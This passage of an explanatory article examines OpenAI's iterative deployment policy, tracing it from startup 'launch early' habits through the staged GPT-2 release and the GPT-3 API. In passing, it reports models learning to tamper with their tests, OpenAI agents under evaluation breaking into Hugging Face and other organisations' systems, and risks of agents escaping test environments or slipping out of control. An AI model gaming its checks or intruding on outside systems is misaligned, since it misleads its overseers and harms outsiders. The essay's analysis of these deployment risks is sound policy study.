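# OpenAI's case for gradual public release as a path to safe AGI

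## The claim and the terms it rests on

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, holds that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will be safer if it arrives gradually rather than suddenly, and that the way to make this happen is to release weaker systems to the public along the way. The company calls this practice iterative deployment. It releases a system to real users, sees what goes wrong, and applies the lessons to the next system and its safeguards.

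The best-known statement of the case is *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI published in February 2023. Its central claim is that "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one," where AGI means AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI's earlier Charter, which Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018, defined AGI in more practical terms, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

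Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still defends iterative deployment. In *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), he counted it among the most important things the company has figured out. In November 2026, when OpenAI was under scrutiny because its AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, he told a New York Times conference that facing reality is the only known way to make the technology safe, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全*, 2026).

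### OpenAI and Sam Altman

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in December 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, according to Wikipedia's *OpenAI*. It released ChatGPT in November 2022. It is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit firm with a stated public purpose, and Wikipedia says a nonprofit foundation has partial control of it. In 2023, OpenAI described a stricter arrangement, in which a nonprofit could override any for-profit interest and shareholders' returns were capped, as protection against the temptation to release something catastrophic. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement with the restructuring. Because OpenAI sells access to its systems, it has a financial interest in arguing that gradual public release is safer, though the argument may still be right.

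Altman left Stanford at 19 to start a company and at 28 took over Y Combinator, a firm that funds and coaches startups. In February 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence might be the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Ten months later he founded OpenAI with Elon Musk. The board dismissed him in late 2023, but he returned within days. The Chinese introduction to an October 2026 interview, 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), gives these details and puts ChatGPT's audience at more than 1.2 billion people a week. An OpenAI release now reaches a large part of humanity, whereas in 2019 "release" could mean posting a file for researchers to download.

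### From training to release

OpenAI's AI models are very large sets of adjustable numbers, and training is the process of setting those numbers. First, the model predicts what comes next in enormous amounts of text, and a computer adjusts the numbers slightly after each error. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts a task many times, a person or an automatic check grades the attempts, and the training process adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. For a programming task, the check may be whether the code passes its tests.

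Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns the score, so a programming model may come out of training better at fixing bugs, or better at tampering with the tests. Alignment is the work of making a system act as people intend, including when nobody is checking. A model can be misaligned without malice. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, defines a model as misaligned when it pursues a goal by means that people did not want or that cross limits they had set, whether or not it is conscious. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025) gives examples ranging from actions with unintended side effects to the undermining of human control. OpenAI treats misuse as a separate problem, in which the system may do exactly as its user asks and the trouble lies with the user.

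Harm can occur when a company trains a system, uses it internally or releases it to the public. A model with tools and a network connection can do damage during an internal test. Yet for years the companies' safety rules centred on release. *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman conceded in September 2026 that rules such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which ties levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards, had focused mainly on releasing finished models and had not covered development. Before any training run that it expects to raise capability significantly, OpenAI now writes a safety case, which is an argument, with evidence, that a specific run or release is acceptably safe. According to Lehane, the company also introduced an alignment test for its Astra model that a new system must pass before OpenAI's own staff can use it more widely.

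Public release is the last of these events. If the dangerous moment comes earlier, during training or testing, users' experience with that system comes too late, and only lessons from previous systems can help.

### Takeoff and continuity

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, a level known as superintelligence. It may take decades or months. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that a slower takeoff is easier to make safe, but it expected the final stages to go quickly even if the start was slow, because an AGI might be able to speed up its own progress. In this process, usually called recursive self-improvement, AI systems do a growing share of the work of building the next, better AI systems. According to Lehane, the fully autonomous version was not happening as of September 2026, although AI agents could already do some research tasks that would take a skilled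 person several days.

Continuity is the view that AI advances in steps, with each system resembling the one before it. OpenAI once pictured AGI as a single moment when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world, but it now regards the first AGI as one point along a series of increasingly useful systems. OpenAI says this difference in outlook explains why the release of ChatGPT split the field. People who expected a sudden jump thought the release harmed safety, while those who expected gradual progress saw it as a chance to learn.

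Takeoff speed is how quickly AI advances, which is separate from continuity, or how closely each system resembles the one before it. Progress could be continuous and still go from harmless to dangerous within a year if the small steps came quickly enough. The developer might learn something from every step before any parliament could pass a law.

### Three purposes of deployment

OpenAI gives three reasons for iterative deployment in one sentence of its March 2025 text: to understand safety and misuse better, to give society time to adapt, and to put the benefits of AI into people's hands. It uses the word "deployment" for all three, but they require different things.

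Public release is supposed to teach the developer how its models fail. 虎嗅网's *奥特曼：AI仍未到“iPhone时刻* (2026) summarises an August 2026 interview in which Altman described how OpenAI gives each generation of models to an enormous public as early as it can and watches for alignment failures and security holes. A large public will try things that no test team would think of. But some of this learning doesn't require public release. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that when staff began limited use of a model built for long tasks, they found new kinds of failure that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests.

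Giving society time does depend on public release, because legislators, schools and hospitals do not prepare for a system they have never encountered. OpenAI hoped in 2023 that people and institutions would come to understand what was happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place while the stakes were still fairly low. But the time available for this is the interval between a system that serves as a warning and a later one that is dangerous. Release lets people see the warning but does not by itself lengthen that interval.

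OpenAI has since widened this purpose to what it calls resilience, society's capacity to make protective changes and to recover from harm. *Built for broad benefit* (2026), by Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, compares AI to the car, which became broadly beneficial once societies had introduced seatbelts, traffic laws, driving licences and crash tests. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) compares it to the internet, which no single company or policy protected, and where the field of cybersecurity grew up to reduce the risk to a level people could live with. In both cases, most of the protection came after the technology was in wide use, which suits OpenAI's case, and people could survive the early accidents. In *Our principles*, Altman says that resilience is not meant as the company's only safety strategy and that OpenAI must also make the systems themselves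 safe.

When GPT-4 came out in 2023, Altman expected the software industry to change at once. It did not, because people kept buying from the same companies and working in the same way. In the August interview, he called this inertia a good feature because it makes the transition smoother. That is plausible for jobs, but inertia hinders preparation, since a ministry that is slow to use AI will probably be slow to regulate it too.

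The June 2026 plan includes giving everyone on Earth "a personal AGI". Benefits such as help with a medical bill are good whether or not AGI turns out well, but Altman and Pachocki also connect spreading them to safety. They write that a future with widely shared power is safer because more of the world can take part in building resilience. In October, Altman told his interviewer that AI could go wrong through loss of control or through an excessive concentration of power in the name of safety. One can accept that danger and still doubt that sharing access would prevent it, since subscribers can use a model but OpenAI keeps it and sets the terms.

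In practice, a release may also serve only one of these purposes well, so an argument for one purpose does not justify the others. OpenAI has listed some alternatives for models too risky to release in the ordinary way: confined settings, access for trusted users only, or releasing tools and technologies that an AI has developed instead of the AI itself. If an unreleased system designed a medicine, many people would benefit, but regulators would learn almost nothing about the system. If only trusted users had access, the developer could learn a good deal from them while the rest of society remained unaware.

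### Two alternatives

A developer could instead build in secret until it had proved its system safe. Outsiders couldn't misuse the system, rivals would have no demonstration to copy, and no customers would be waiting for the next version. OpenAI argues that a developer working this way would never get that proof. It wrote in 2023 that most expert predictions about AI have been wrong, which makes "planning in a vacuum very difficult", and that a developer that emerged with a finished AGI would have only one chance to get it right. Altman said in August 2026 that you cannot solve the problem by cutting yourself off from reality. Even if the system itself were safe, society would have had no experience with anything like it.

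OpenAI's argument is strong against total secrecy but weaker against a middle course, in which a company tests with its own staff, then with trusted outsiders, and releases late. OpenAI uses those methods too. It also made its approach conditional in 2023, writing that it would significantly change its plans if the balance between the upsides and downsides of deployment shifted.

The other alternative is not to build AGI yet. Supporters of this view argue that nobody knows how to align a system smarter than its makers, that practice on weaker systems may never teach us how, and that we should wait until the science and the institutions are ready. OpenAI replied in 2023 that the possible gains are so great that it is neither possible nor desirable for society to stop development "forever". But the proposal is to halt only until certain conditions are met, which is harder to argue against.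 OpenAI partly conceded this at the time, saying that the most advanced projects might one day have to agree to limit the growth of the computing power they use and to slow down together at critical junctures.

By 2026 the camps disagreed less. In July, workers at the leading companies called for a slowdown, as CBS News reported in *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*. In September Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, argued that the industry must "pace the frontier", and Altman publicly agreed in a reply quoted in Reece's *Pacing the frontier* (2026). Pacing means deliberately advancing more slowly than is possible, without stopping, so that safeguards keep up. OpenAI still rejects a halt. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call it imperative to keep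 building smarter AI, but they also want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grows, according to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026). Much of the remaining disagreement is over what evidence should trigger a slowdown and who gets to judge it.

### The main documents

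- 2018, *OpenAI Charter*: OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first.
- February 2023, *Planning for AGI and beyond*: OpenAI makes the full case for a gradual transition through successive releases.
- March 2025, *How we think about safety and alignment*: OpenAI adopts continuity as its reason for learning from each system in turn.
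- November 2025, *AI progress and recommendations*: OpenAI calls for a resilience ecosystem and says nobody should deploy superintelligence without robust alignment and control.
- April 2026, *Our principles*: Altman presents resilience as an expansion of iterative deployment and accepts that OpenAI may have to trade some user empowerment for it.
- June 2026, *Built for broad benefit*: Altman and Pachocki set the goal of an automated AI researcher and ask for an international body able to slow frontier development.
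- September 2026, *The AI policy window is open*: Lehane asks Congress for mandatory safety rules, days before Altman's post on pacing and safety cases.
- November 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*: OpenAI proposes a starting point for shared safety standards.

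## Launching early as a startup habit, 2005 to 2019

Sam Altman advised other companies to release early long before OpenAI had anything to release. He learned the rule at Y Combinator, where he was a startup founder in 2005 and president from 2014 to 2019. The rule closely resembles what OpenAI later called iterative deployment, but it is less clear that OpenAI's policy came from there, or that a rule for web startups suits a technology whose mistakes can hurt people who never chose to use it.

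### The method

Paul Graham, the programmer who co-founded Y Combinator, wrote in *The Hardest Lessons for Startups to Learn* (2006) that the advice he repeated most was to get a first version out fast and improve it based on users' reactions. He thought users hate bugs but will put up with a product that does very little if more is coming. He also thought it dangerous for a web company to guess what its users will like, because it doesn't know who they are. One of his examples was Wufoo, which let some 83,000 people try its tool for building online forms before the database behind it was ready. Linux users complained that the tool relied too heavily on Flash, a browser plug-in, and Wufoo rewrote it before more of the product depended on Flash. Three years later, Graham (2009) argued that you haven't really started work on a product until you launch it, because launching teaches you what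 you should have been building.

Eric Ries turned this sort of advice into a procedure. In a Stanford talk, *Evangelizing for the Lean Startup* (Ries, 2009), he described a company that spent five years and about $40 million building a product in secret. The engineering was excellent and newspapers covered the launch, but customers didn't like the product. At his next company, IMVU, which made a chat program with 3D characters, Ries shipped a version after six months that could crash the customer's computer, and he charged for it. Few people bought it, but those who did taught him what it needed to become.

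Ries's procedure is a loop, usually called build-measure-learn. The company turns an idea into a product, measures what people do with it, learns whether the idea was any good, and repeats. Ries judged every practice by whether it shortened the time needed to complete the whole loop. His "minimum viable product" is the smallest set of features that lets the company start learning from early enthusiasts. He thought founders always overestimated how much that required, so he told them to halve what they had in mind three times.

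Ries's treatment of mistakes matters most for the comparison with AI. At IMVU, a programmer's change went live in about 20 minutes. If someone had turned the checkout button white on a white background, so that nobody could pay, the monitoring system would have detected the collapse in business figures, undone the change and blocked further ones until a person had found the cause. In the slides for a 2012 lecture, *The Lean Startup* (Ries, 2012), he summarized this approach as "Fast response over prevention", alongside the rule that a team should have every problem once.

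Altman published his own version of the advice to launch early in November 2015, in *Startup Playbook*, a guide for founders funded by Y Combinator. He told them to build a "product improvement engine" by watching people use the product, working out which parts are below standard, fixing them, and repeating the process. He wrote that gains of 5% a week compound; over a year, they come to roughly a twelvefold improvement. He also advised founders to launch sooner than they would think right instead of saving everything for one big public release.

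### A founder who feared the technology

Altman had close ties to this school. His location-sharing company, Loopt, was in Y Combinator's first batch in the summer of 2005, and Graham thanked him for reading drafts of the 2006 essay that opens with "Release Early". Green Dot, a payments company, bought Loopt in 2012. In *Sam Altman for President* (Graham, 2014), Graham handed the presidency of Y Combinator to Altman and wrote that Altman had been involved with it for only about a month less than he had. By September 2016 Altman was both president of Y Combinator and co-chairman of OpenAI. He left Y Combinator in 2019 and became OpenAI's chief executive.

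Nine months before the *Playbook*, in February 2015, Altman had published two blog posts on superhuman machine intelligence that took a very different attitude to error. He considered such a machine a grave threat, and wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* that it needn't be hostile to be one (Altman, 2015). It might not care about us, and wipe us out while pursuing some goal that needed the resources we use. As a student in Stanford's AI lab, he had noticed that programs often achieve the goals their makers set in ways nobody predicted. He thought progress might look slow and then suddenly "go vertical", though he allowed that it might also be too gradual for us to notice much.

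In the second post, Altman called for regulation and said governments should watch the companies doing this work. Past a certain point, he suggested, the law could require developers to work only on computers with no network connection, get a person's approval for each round of self-improvement, and submit parts of the code to outside review. The first superhuman system should watch for others like it and otherwise have no effect on the world. His reason was that a bug could be disastrous. He was putting prevention ahead of fast response, the reverse of Ries's rule. He did not propose in either post that developers release weaker systems to the public so that society could get used to them.

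Altman apparently saw no conflict in holding both views. In June 2015 he told an interviewer that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". Galef (2015) quotes the remark from Business Insider in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*. In the same interview, Altman said that if he were Barack Obama, he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research.

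### How the two views met

Altman's later statements document part of this history. In an interview that Y Combinator (2018) published, he said he had become president of Y Combinator convinced that the model that worked for software companies would also work for AI, biology and energy. He was talking about funding companies, not about releasing dangerous systems. He most clearly linked the startup habit of launching early to safety in February 2025, when he wrote in *Three Observations* that OpenAI was "launching products early and often" partly to give society and the technology time to co-evolve.

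Commentators have inferred a connection between OpenAI's release policy and startup practice. Analytics India Magazine linked Altman's way of working to Y Combinator, which prized speed above all and saw no reason to hold back an unfinished product. When Altman promised in April 2026 that OpenAI would learn quickly and course-correct, TechRadar's *'We will learn quickly and course-correct'* (2026) took him to mean shipping, improving and repeating, and found that hard to reconcile with the safety language around it. The policy does resemble startup practice, but the resemblance doesn't establish that it came from there.

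Some of Altman's own remarks count against the idea that the startup habit drove OpenAI. "OpenAI went against all of the YC advice," he told John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, as Fortune (2023) reported. In a longer remark that Rickard quotes in *The Contrarian Strategy of OpenAI*, Altman said he felt so bad about his old advice, including the rule that you have to launch right away, that he was thinking of deleting his whole blog. OpenAI took four and a half years to launch a product, which is a long time if the startup habit was driving it. But it spent most of those years as a research nonprofit with nothing to sell, and its first product came little more than a year after Altman took over as chief executive, so the dates are consistent with either explanation.

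The rival account is that the policy grew out of OpenAI's research and the arguments over what to release. Altman supports this account in *Our principles*, where he wrote that nervousness about releasing GPT-2, a text-writing model of 2019, led the company to discover iterative deployment. If so, the policy began as a reason for holding something back. Graham's advice was aimed at founders who take too long to launch, so it doesn't easily explain why a company would delay a finished model because it might do harm. Altman's recollections aren't perfectly consistent, though. In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), he recalled feeling in the early days that it "didn't seem quite right" to develop the technology without experience of operating it in the real world. That instinct seems to predate GPT-2 and sounds rather like a startup founder's.

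Most likely, worry about particular models produced the policy, while Altman's background made him quick to adopt it and gave him the vocabulary for it. The startup approach and the safety concern both start from distrust of forecasts. Ries mocked founders who believed their own five-year spreadsheets, and Altman had seen programs do what nobody predicted. But that distrust is a reason to launch early only when mistakes do little harm, and when a mistake may be fatal it is a reason to confine the system, as Altman proposed in February 2015. To get from confinement to early release, he also had to assume that early systems are too weak to do irreparable harm and that they are similar enough to later ones for people to learn about the later ones from them. The safety case for early release depends on both assumptions, but he had stated neither of them in the *Playbook* or the blog posts.

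### Who pays for a mistake

A startup can use Ries's method because its mistakes do little damage, can be undone, and fall on the firm and on customers who chose to take part. Altman relied on the same facts when he talked about risk. He said in the 2018 interview that a poor student whose startup fails is two years older but otherwise back where they started, with no money and no reputation. An investor is in an even better position. Y Combinator had funded 720 companies by the time of Altman's 2014 Stanford lectures, and it could do very well even if most of them failed. Graham's evidence is similarly limited to harm to the company. He had seen many startups die from releasing too slowly and none from releasing too quickly, but a release can hurt other people while the company thrives.

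Ries knew that his method had a limit. He said in the Stanford talk that if you have only one shot, building the most perfect product you can is "perfectly rational", but he thought that startups usually get more than one.

A chatbot passes much of this test. Most of its errors are small, and the people who encounter them have chosen to use it. The model runs on the company's own computers, so the company can restore the previous version almost as easily as IMVU could restore a button. (A developer that publishes the model for anyone to download can't do this, because it can't recall the copies.) But restoring the old version doesn't undo what somebody did last week on bad advice, and a chatbot can reach far more people. IMVU's first advertisements brought in 100 visitors a day. If a product seriously harmed one user in a million, the first case would turn up after about 27 years at that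 rate. With 1.2 billion people a week, roughly the audience ChatGPT had reached by late 2026, there would be 1,200 cases in the first week. An enormous public does find rare failures quickly, as OpenAI argues, but it finds them when they harm users.

When someone uses a model to carry out a cyberattack, the victim never agreed to the risk. The company can cut off the attacker's access within minutes, but it can't undo the theft of records. It also has a harder time learning from the failure. Ries wanted his early customers to complain, and they did, but an attacker has no reason to report that the model helped. The company has to look for misuse that the attacker is trying to hide.

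A model that can find security holes in software can also help fix them, and a hole stays fixed once it is repaired. In April 2026 Altman called for rapidly using such models to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure. This is a good argument for giving defenders early access, but a much weaker one for giving everyone access on the same day.

The analogy is weakest for systems that act on their own. Ries's method depends on a monitor that can spot a bad change and reverse it before much has happened, but an agent can take many steps before anyone looks, some of them on machines that its maker doesn't control. The method also depends on having a safe place to experiment. Everyone at IMVU could run a simulated copy of the product on a desktop computer and break it without hurting anybody. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that the company was still evaluating broke into Hugging Face,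 a platform for sharing AI models. A startup's product is safe before launch, but these agents harmed an outsider with no customer involved. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman and his interviewer later debated whether OpenAI had taken security seriously before the break-in.

The extreme case is the system that Altman feared in 2015, where one error might leave no chance to correct it. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), published within days of OpenAI's founding, illustrated the danger with a thought experiment about an atomic device that any household could build from instructions, and that would blow up half the planet if built slightly wrong. Elites send the instructions to every household so that no country can monopolise the weapon, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed. The essay was criticising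 OpenAI's original idea of spreading AI as widely as possible. A company that keeps the model on its own servers and can cut off a customer is in a better position, but it still can't rely on learning from each problem after it happens if a single failure could be catastrophic.

### The record of theory without users

Defenders of early release can reply that companies have tried the alternative and it works badly. The people at Ries's secretive first company were, in his words, "ungodly smart" and executed their plan flawlessly, but they were wrong about the one thing that mattered. Even at IMVU, his team reasoned on a whiteboard that nobody would join a new chat network without their friends, so the product had to plug into the existing ones. Ries spent six months writing that software, and all of it was wasted. Graham cited the physicist Richard Feynman's remark that nature has more imagination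 than people do, and concluded that you learn more by looking at the world than by thinking.

On this view, a safety researcher who designs protections for an imaginary superintelligence is in Ries's position during those six months, except that no customer will ever point out the mistake. Altman now calls the worry over GPT-2 misplaced, which gives OpenAI its own example of a wrong forecast. In December 2025 he called iterative deployment one of OpenAI's best decisions ever and said that the policy, controversial at first, had become the industry standard.

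The reply is strong wherever the unknown is human behaviour. Nobody could have worked out from first principles how hundreds of millions of people would come to rely on a chatbot, just as Ries couldn't deduce what his customers wanted. But all of these startup stories are about that kind of ignorance, and customers are poorly placed to tell whether an agent will break out of its test environment. Altman's 2015 remark that programs reach their goals in unpredicted ways has also held up well, since it describes a programming model that learns to tamper with its tests. He learned this from running programs in a university lab, not from users.

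## The first gradual releases: GPT-2 and GPT-3, 2019 to 2022

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a news story for several paragraphs. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, and was trained on data from 8 million web pages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed ways people might misuse such a model: writing misleading news articles, impersonating others online, flooding social media with abusive or fake posts, and automating spam and phishing. The company released a much smaller version for researchers and withheld the full model, the training code and the data.

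GPT-2 was weak by later standards. It sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and even on subjects that were common in its training data, such as Brexit, only about half of its attempts were reasonable. But it alarmed people inside OpenAI at the time. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, which draws on 42 interviews with people in AI research, reconstructs how the company reached its release decision. A senior staff member recalled colleagues saying that the model shouldn't come out before the American midterm elections of November 2018. That winter, the same person generated fake news about Theresa May and sent samples to colleagues, who grew more worried.

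Fear of GPT-2 itself was only part of the motive. Staff expected much stronger models within a few years and thought that researchers used to publishing everything would need time to change their habits. They also saw that Google researchers had just listed "generating realistic, long articles" among the exciting uses of a similar design, and they wanted to raise the dangers first. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that people building AGI would need many past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating some. Practising a cautious release could be worthwhile even if GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, which is one reason people later argued over what the release had proved.

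*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), published the day after the announcement, reported that academics had reacted largely negatively, saying that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to get publicity. Shevlane thinks any laboratory in this position will meet the same suspicion, because calling a model dangerously new also means claiming credit for a breakthrough.

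### Four sizes in nine months

In February, OpenAI had promised only to discuss its release strategy again in six months, not to release the larger versions. In May, it named its approach "staged release" and began releasing progressively larger versions. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's closing report on the experiment, Solaiman and colleagues (2019) wrote that the time between releases allowed for analysis of risks and benefits as the models grew.

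| Date in 2019 | Parameters released | What OpenAI did alongside |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Withheld the three larger sizes |
| May | 355 million | Offered the two largest sizes to selected partners; published samples of text from all four |
| 20 August | 774 million | Published partners' early results and a standard agreement for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Published a program for detecting GPT-2's text |

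(Older accounts give the two smallest sizes as 117 and 345 million. OpenAI had miscounted, as it explains in the notes to its published code, *gpt-2*.)

OpenAI planned to use evidence from each release to decide whether to make the next. If spammers took up the 774-million-parameter model, OpenAI could still withhold the largest one, and in August it said that misuse or a partner's findings might lead it to do so. It also took competitors into account. When it released the second model in May, it noted that many others could already train something similar, so withholding it would have achieved little.

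Four outside groups studied the larger models under agreements with OpenAI. One, at the University of Oregon, examined bias, and another, at the University of Texas at Austin, tested whether GPT-2's output was still detectable after further training on specialised text. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell studied whether people believed what the model wrote. In one group of readers, 72% judged its articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. The 72% reflects human selection as well as the model's writing, because a person had first picked out the better samples, as a propagandist would.

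Cornell then surveyed readers to compare the credibility of the different model sizes on a ten-point scale. The 355-million model scored 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that the small gain at the last step made it more inclined to publish. This is the best example of staged release working as intended, since OpenAI used a comparison with the models already public to help decide what to do with the next one. But the survey addressed only part of OpenAI's original fear. It couldn't measure the risk of deception at scale, which depends on how cheaply someone can produce thousands of passable articles.

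Researchers on extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts and showed that it could then produce propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, but the company had estimated in August that a working system would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy because platforms handle so much text. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of human-written posts would mislabel 10,000 of every million.

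OpenAI released the full model anyway, reporting "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no case of anyone doing it. This was mildly reassuring at best, because once people have downloaded a model they can run it on their own machines, where its developer can't see what they do with it. OpenAI more or less admitted this when it said it could not be aware of all threats.

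### The copies

The gradual release of GPT-2 depended on nobody else publishing a similar model. Shevlane puts the computing cost of reproducing GPT-2 at roughly $25,000 to $50,000. The training text came from the public web, and OpenAI had published the model's design.

In late May 2019, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI presented the first rival, Grover, a model built to write fake news so that they could study how to detect it. Readers found its propaganda more trustworthy than propaganda written by humans. Like OpenAI, the team did not post the largest version, but it published the training code and sent the model to researchers who asked by email, after the lead author looked up their names on Google.

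In June a German undergraduate, Connor Leahy, announced that he had rebuilt the full GPT-2 and would publish it unless somebody changed his mind. The work had taken him about 200 hours and about $43,000 worth of free computing time from Google, which wanted to show that its chips were good for training such models. Clark called him and explained how propagandists might use GPT-2, which moved him only a little. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of superintelligent AI, told him that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm. But researchers with something more dangerous would one day need to be able to take their time, he said, and Leahy could help make that normal. Leahy agreed at once and did not release his model, which turned out to be much worse than the original.

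On 22 August 2019, two days after OpenAI released its 774-million-parameter model, two graduate students at Brown University announced a full-size copy of GPT-2 that anyone could download. They had used about $500,000 of free computing, most of it wasted on experiments, and one of them thought a patient person could make a copy for under $10,000. In September, a team at the software company Salesforce published a slightly larger model that let users steer the content. The Grover team then released its largest version too, on the grounds that similar models were already out.

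Several companies did delay or withhold models. Hugging Face and the Israeli firm AI21 matched OpenAI's schedule, although AI21 thought the danger was exaggerated. The chipmaker NVIDIA kept an 8.3-billion-parameter model to itself, apparently to avoid bad publicity. OpenAI said in November that, although larger models were now available, it had completed its plan to give the field a full test case of staged release. One of its staff admitted to Shevlane that the copies had influenced the final release.

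Shevlane calls the experiment a partial success that kept an equivalent model out of malicious hands for about four to seven months. A single developer can delay access this way only while everyone else able to build the model also waits, and with GPT-2 that group included students. The delay's value depends on how people used the time. In April a member of OpenAI's policy team warned that the company was nowhere near having enough research to make good release decisions, and four partner groups could add only a limited amount.

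Restricting researchers' access to GPT-2 also encouraged copying. The Grover team and the Brown students both wanted to study the model, and built their own when they couldn't get the access they needed. Bommasani and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, later proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access. Testers would then have less reason to fear losing their place over an unflattering result.

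### GPT-3 behind an interface

GPT-3, OpenAI's next model, was too expensive for a student to copy. It had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and took over a hundred times as much computation to train. OpenAI published a paper on it in May 2020 and in June began offering access through an application programming interface, or API. A customer's program sent text to OpenAI's servers and received GPT-3's continuation, while the model stayed with OpenAI.

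By offering the model through its own interface, OpenAI could scan the text going in and coming out, limit how much each customer used, vet the products developers wanted to build, and close accounts. OpenAI argued that because nobody could predict every use, it was "inherently safer" to start with limited access and broaden it than to publish a model it could never take back. It promised to cut off obviously harmful uses, including harassment, spam and fake grassroots campaigns, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research*. The interface opened as a private trial. By September, OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications (OpenAI, 2020), and it removed the waiting list only when it felt more confident of catching misuse.

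OpenAI could only choose which GPT-2 files to publish, but it offered GPT-3 through an interface that let it permit some uses, forbid others, and change the rules quickly. The interface also eased the conflict over research, since academics could experiment with the model without OpenAI having to trust their universities with a copy. Outsiders could send prompts to GPT-3 but could not examine its parameters, which was less access than many wanted.

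These controls would have meant little if people could download an equivalent model elsewhere, but GPT-3's size made it hard to replicate. Leahy, who had come to believe that safety researchers needed an open version, helped found EleutherAI, a volunteer group, to build one. Google could not spare enough chips this time. The group released a 6-billion-parameter model in the summer of 2021 and a 20-billion-parameter model in February 2022. The larger model came about two years after OpenAI had trained GPT-3 and was only a ninth of its size. OpenAI had thus gained years, compared with the months it gained from the staged release of GPT-2. The advantage had run out by the end of 2022, when the systems already released included a downloadable 175-billion-parameter model from Meta, as Solaiman (2023) lists in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*.

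She also found that restricted releases of language models became more common after GPT-2, especially for powerful models from large companies. Caution may explain some of this, but a company also has to keep control of its model if it wants to charge for it. OpenAI's interface began as an internal tool that let more staff experiment with GPT-3. They soon realised it might sell. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before.

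Selling access to GPT-3 risked encouraging others to race towards AGI, a harm that monitoring customers would not reveal. Some staff had feared this and hoped to draw little attention to the model. They delayed the paper by some months and made it long and dull, and the company published no blog post about it. Then, in July 2020, early users of the interface showed the public what GPT-3 could do, including writing working software, and it became one of the most talked-about AI systems yet built. Leahy told Shevlane that serious researchers had thought it silly to just make models bigger until OpenAI showed that it worked, and he called that demonstration potentially "one of the most dangerous things anyone has done".

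### The misuse OpenAI expected and the misuse it found

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes what the company had learned after nearly two years of running the interface. OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation, the main worry in the GPT-2 debate, and for people using Codex, its programming model, to write malicious software. It reported stopping hundreds of actors who were trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including promoting dubious medical products and getting the model to act out racist fantasies.

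As a safeguard, OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's output, because past propaganda campaigns had employed people to write long misleading articles. When it let a small number of customers generate longer texts, it found that the caps had made little difference to how often people broke the rules. It came to suspect that short posts, which can make a misleading story look popular, might be the greater danger.

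Standard academic tests were little help either. Some measured one narrow thing, such as whether a model associated certain jobs with men, while others grouped every sort of bad output together as "toxicity". Many used multiple-choice questions, although customers were asking the model to write, and the test prompts often looked nothing like what customers typed. The tests also left out kinds of output that OpenAI had found to accompany misuse, such as erotic content. The company built its own measures of toxicity and programs to recognise forbidden content, then used them to filter the training data for later models. It had filtered GPT-3's data less aggressively because it had thought of GPT-3 as an internal research model.

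This is good evidence for part of OpenAI's case, because its experts had guessed wrong about what people would do and learned otherwise from real customers. But the account is OpenAI's own, and it gives no figures for how much misuse went undetected or how often the new safeguards worked. The mistakes also did little harm. OpenAI admitted that it had been slow to act on some kinds of misuse for which it had no clear policy, but with medical spam the policy could safely wait until after it had closed the account. GPT-3 also left people to act on what it wrote, so two years of watching customers taught OpenAI much more about spammers than about AI systems that act on their own.

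### InstructGPT

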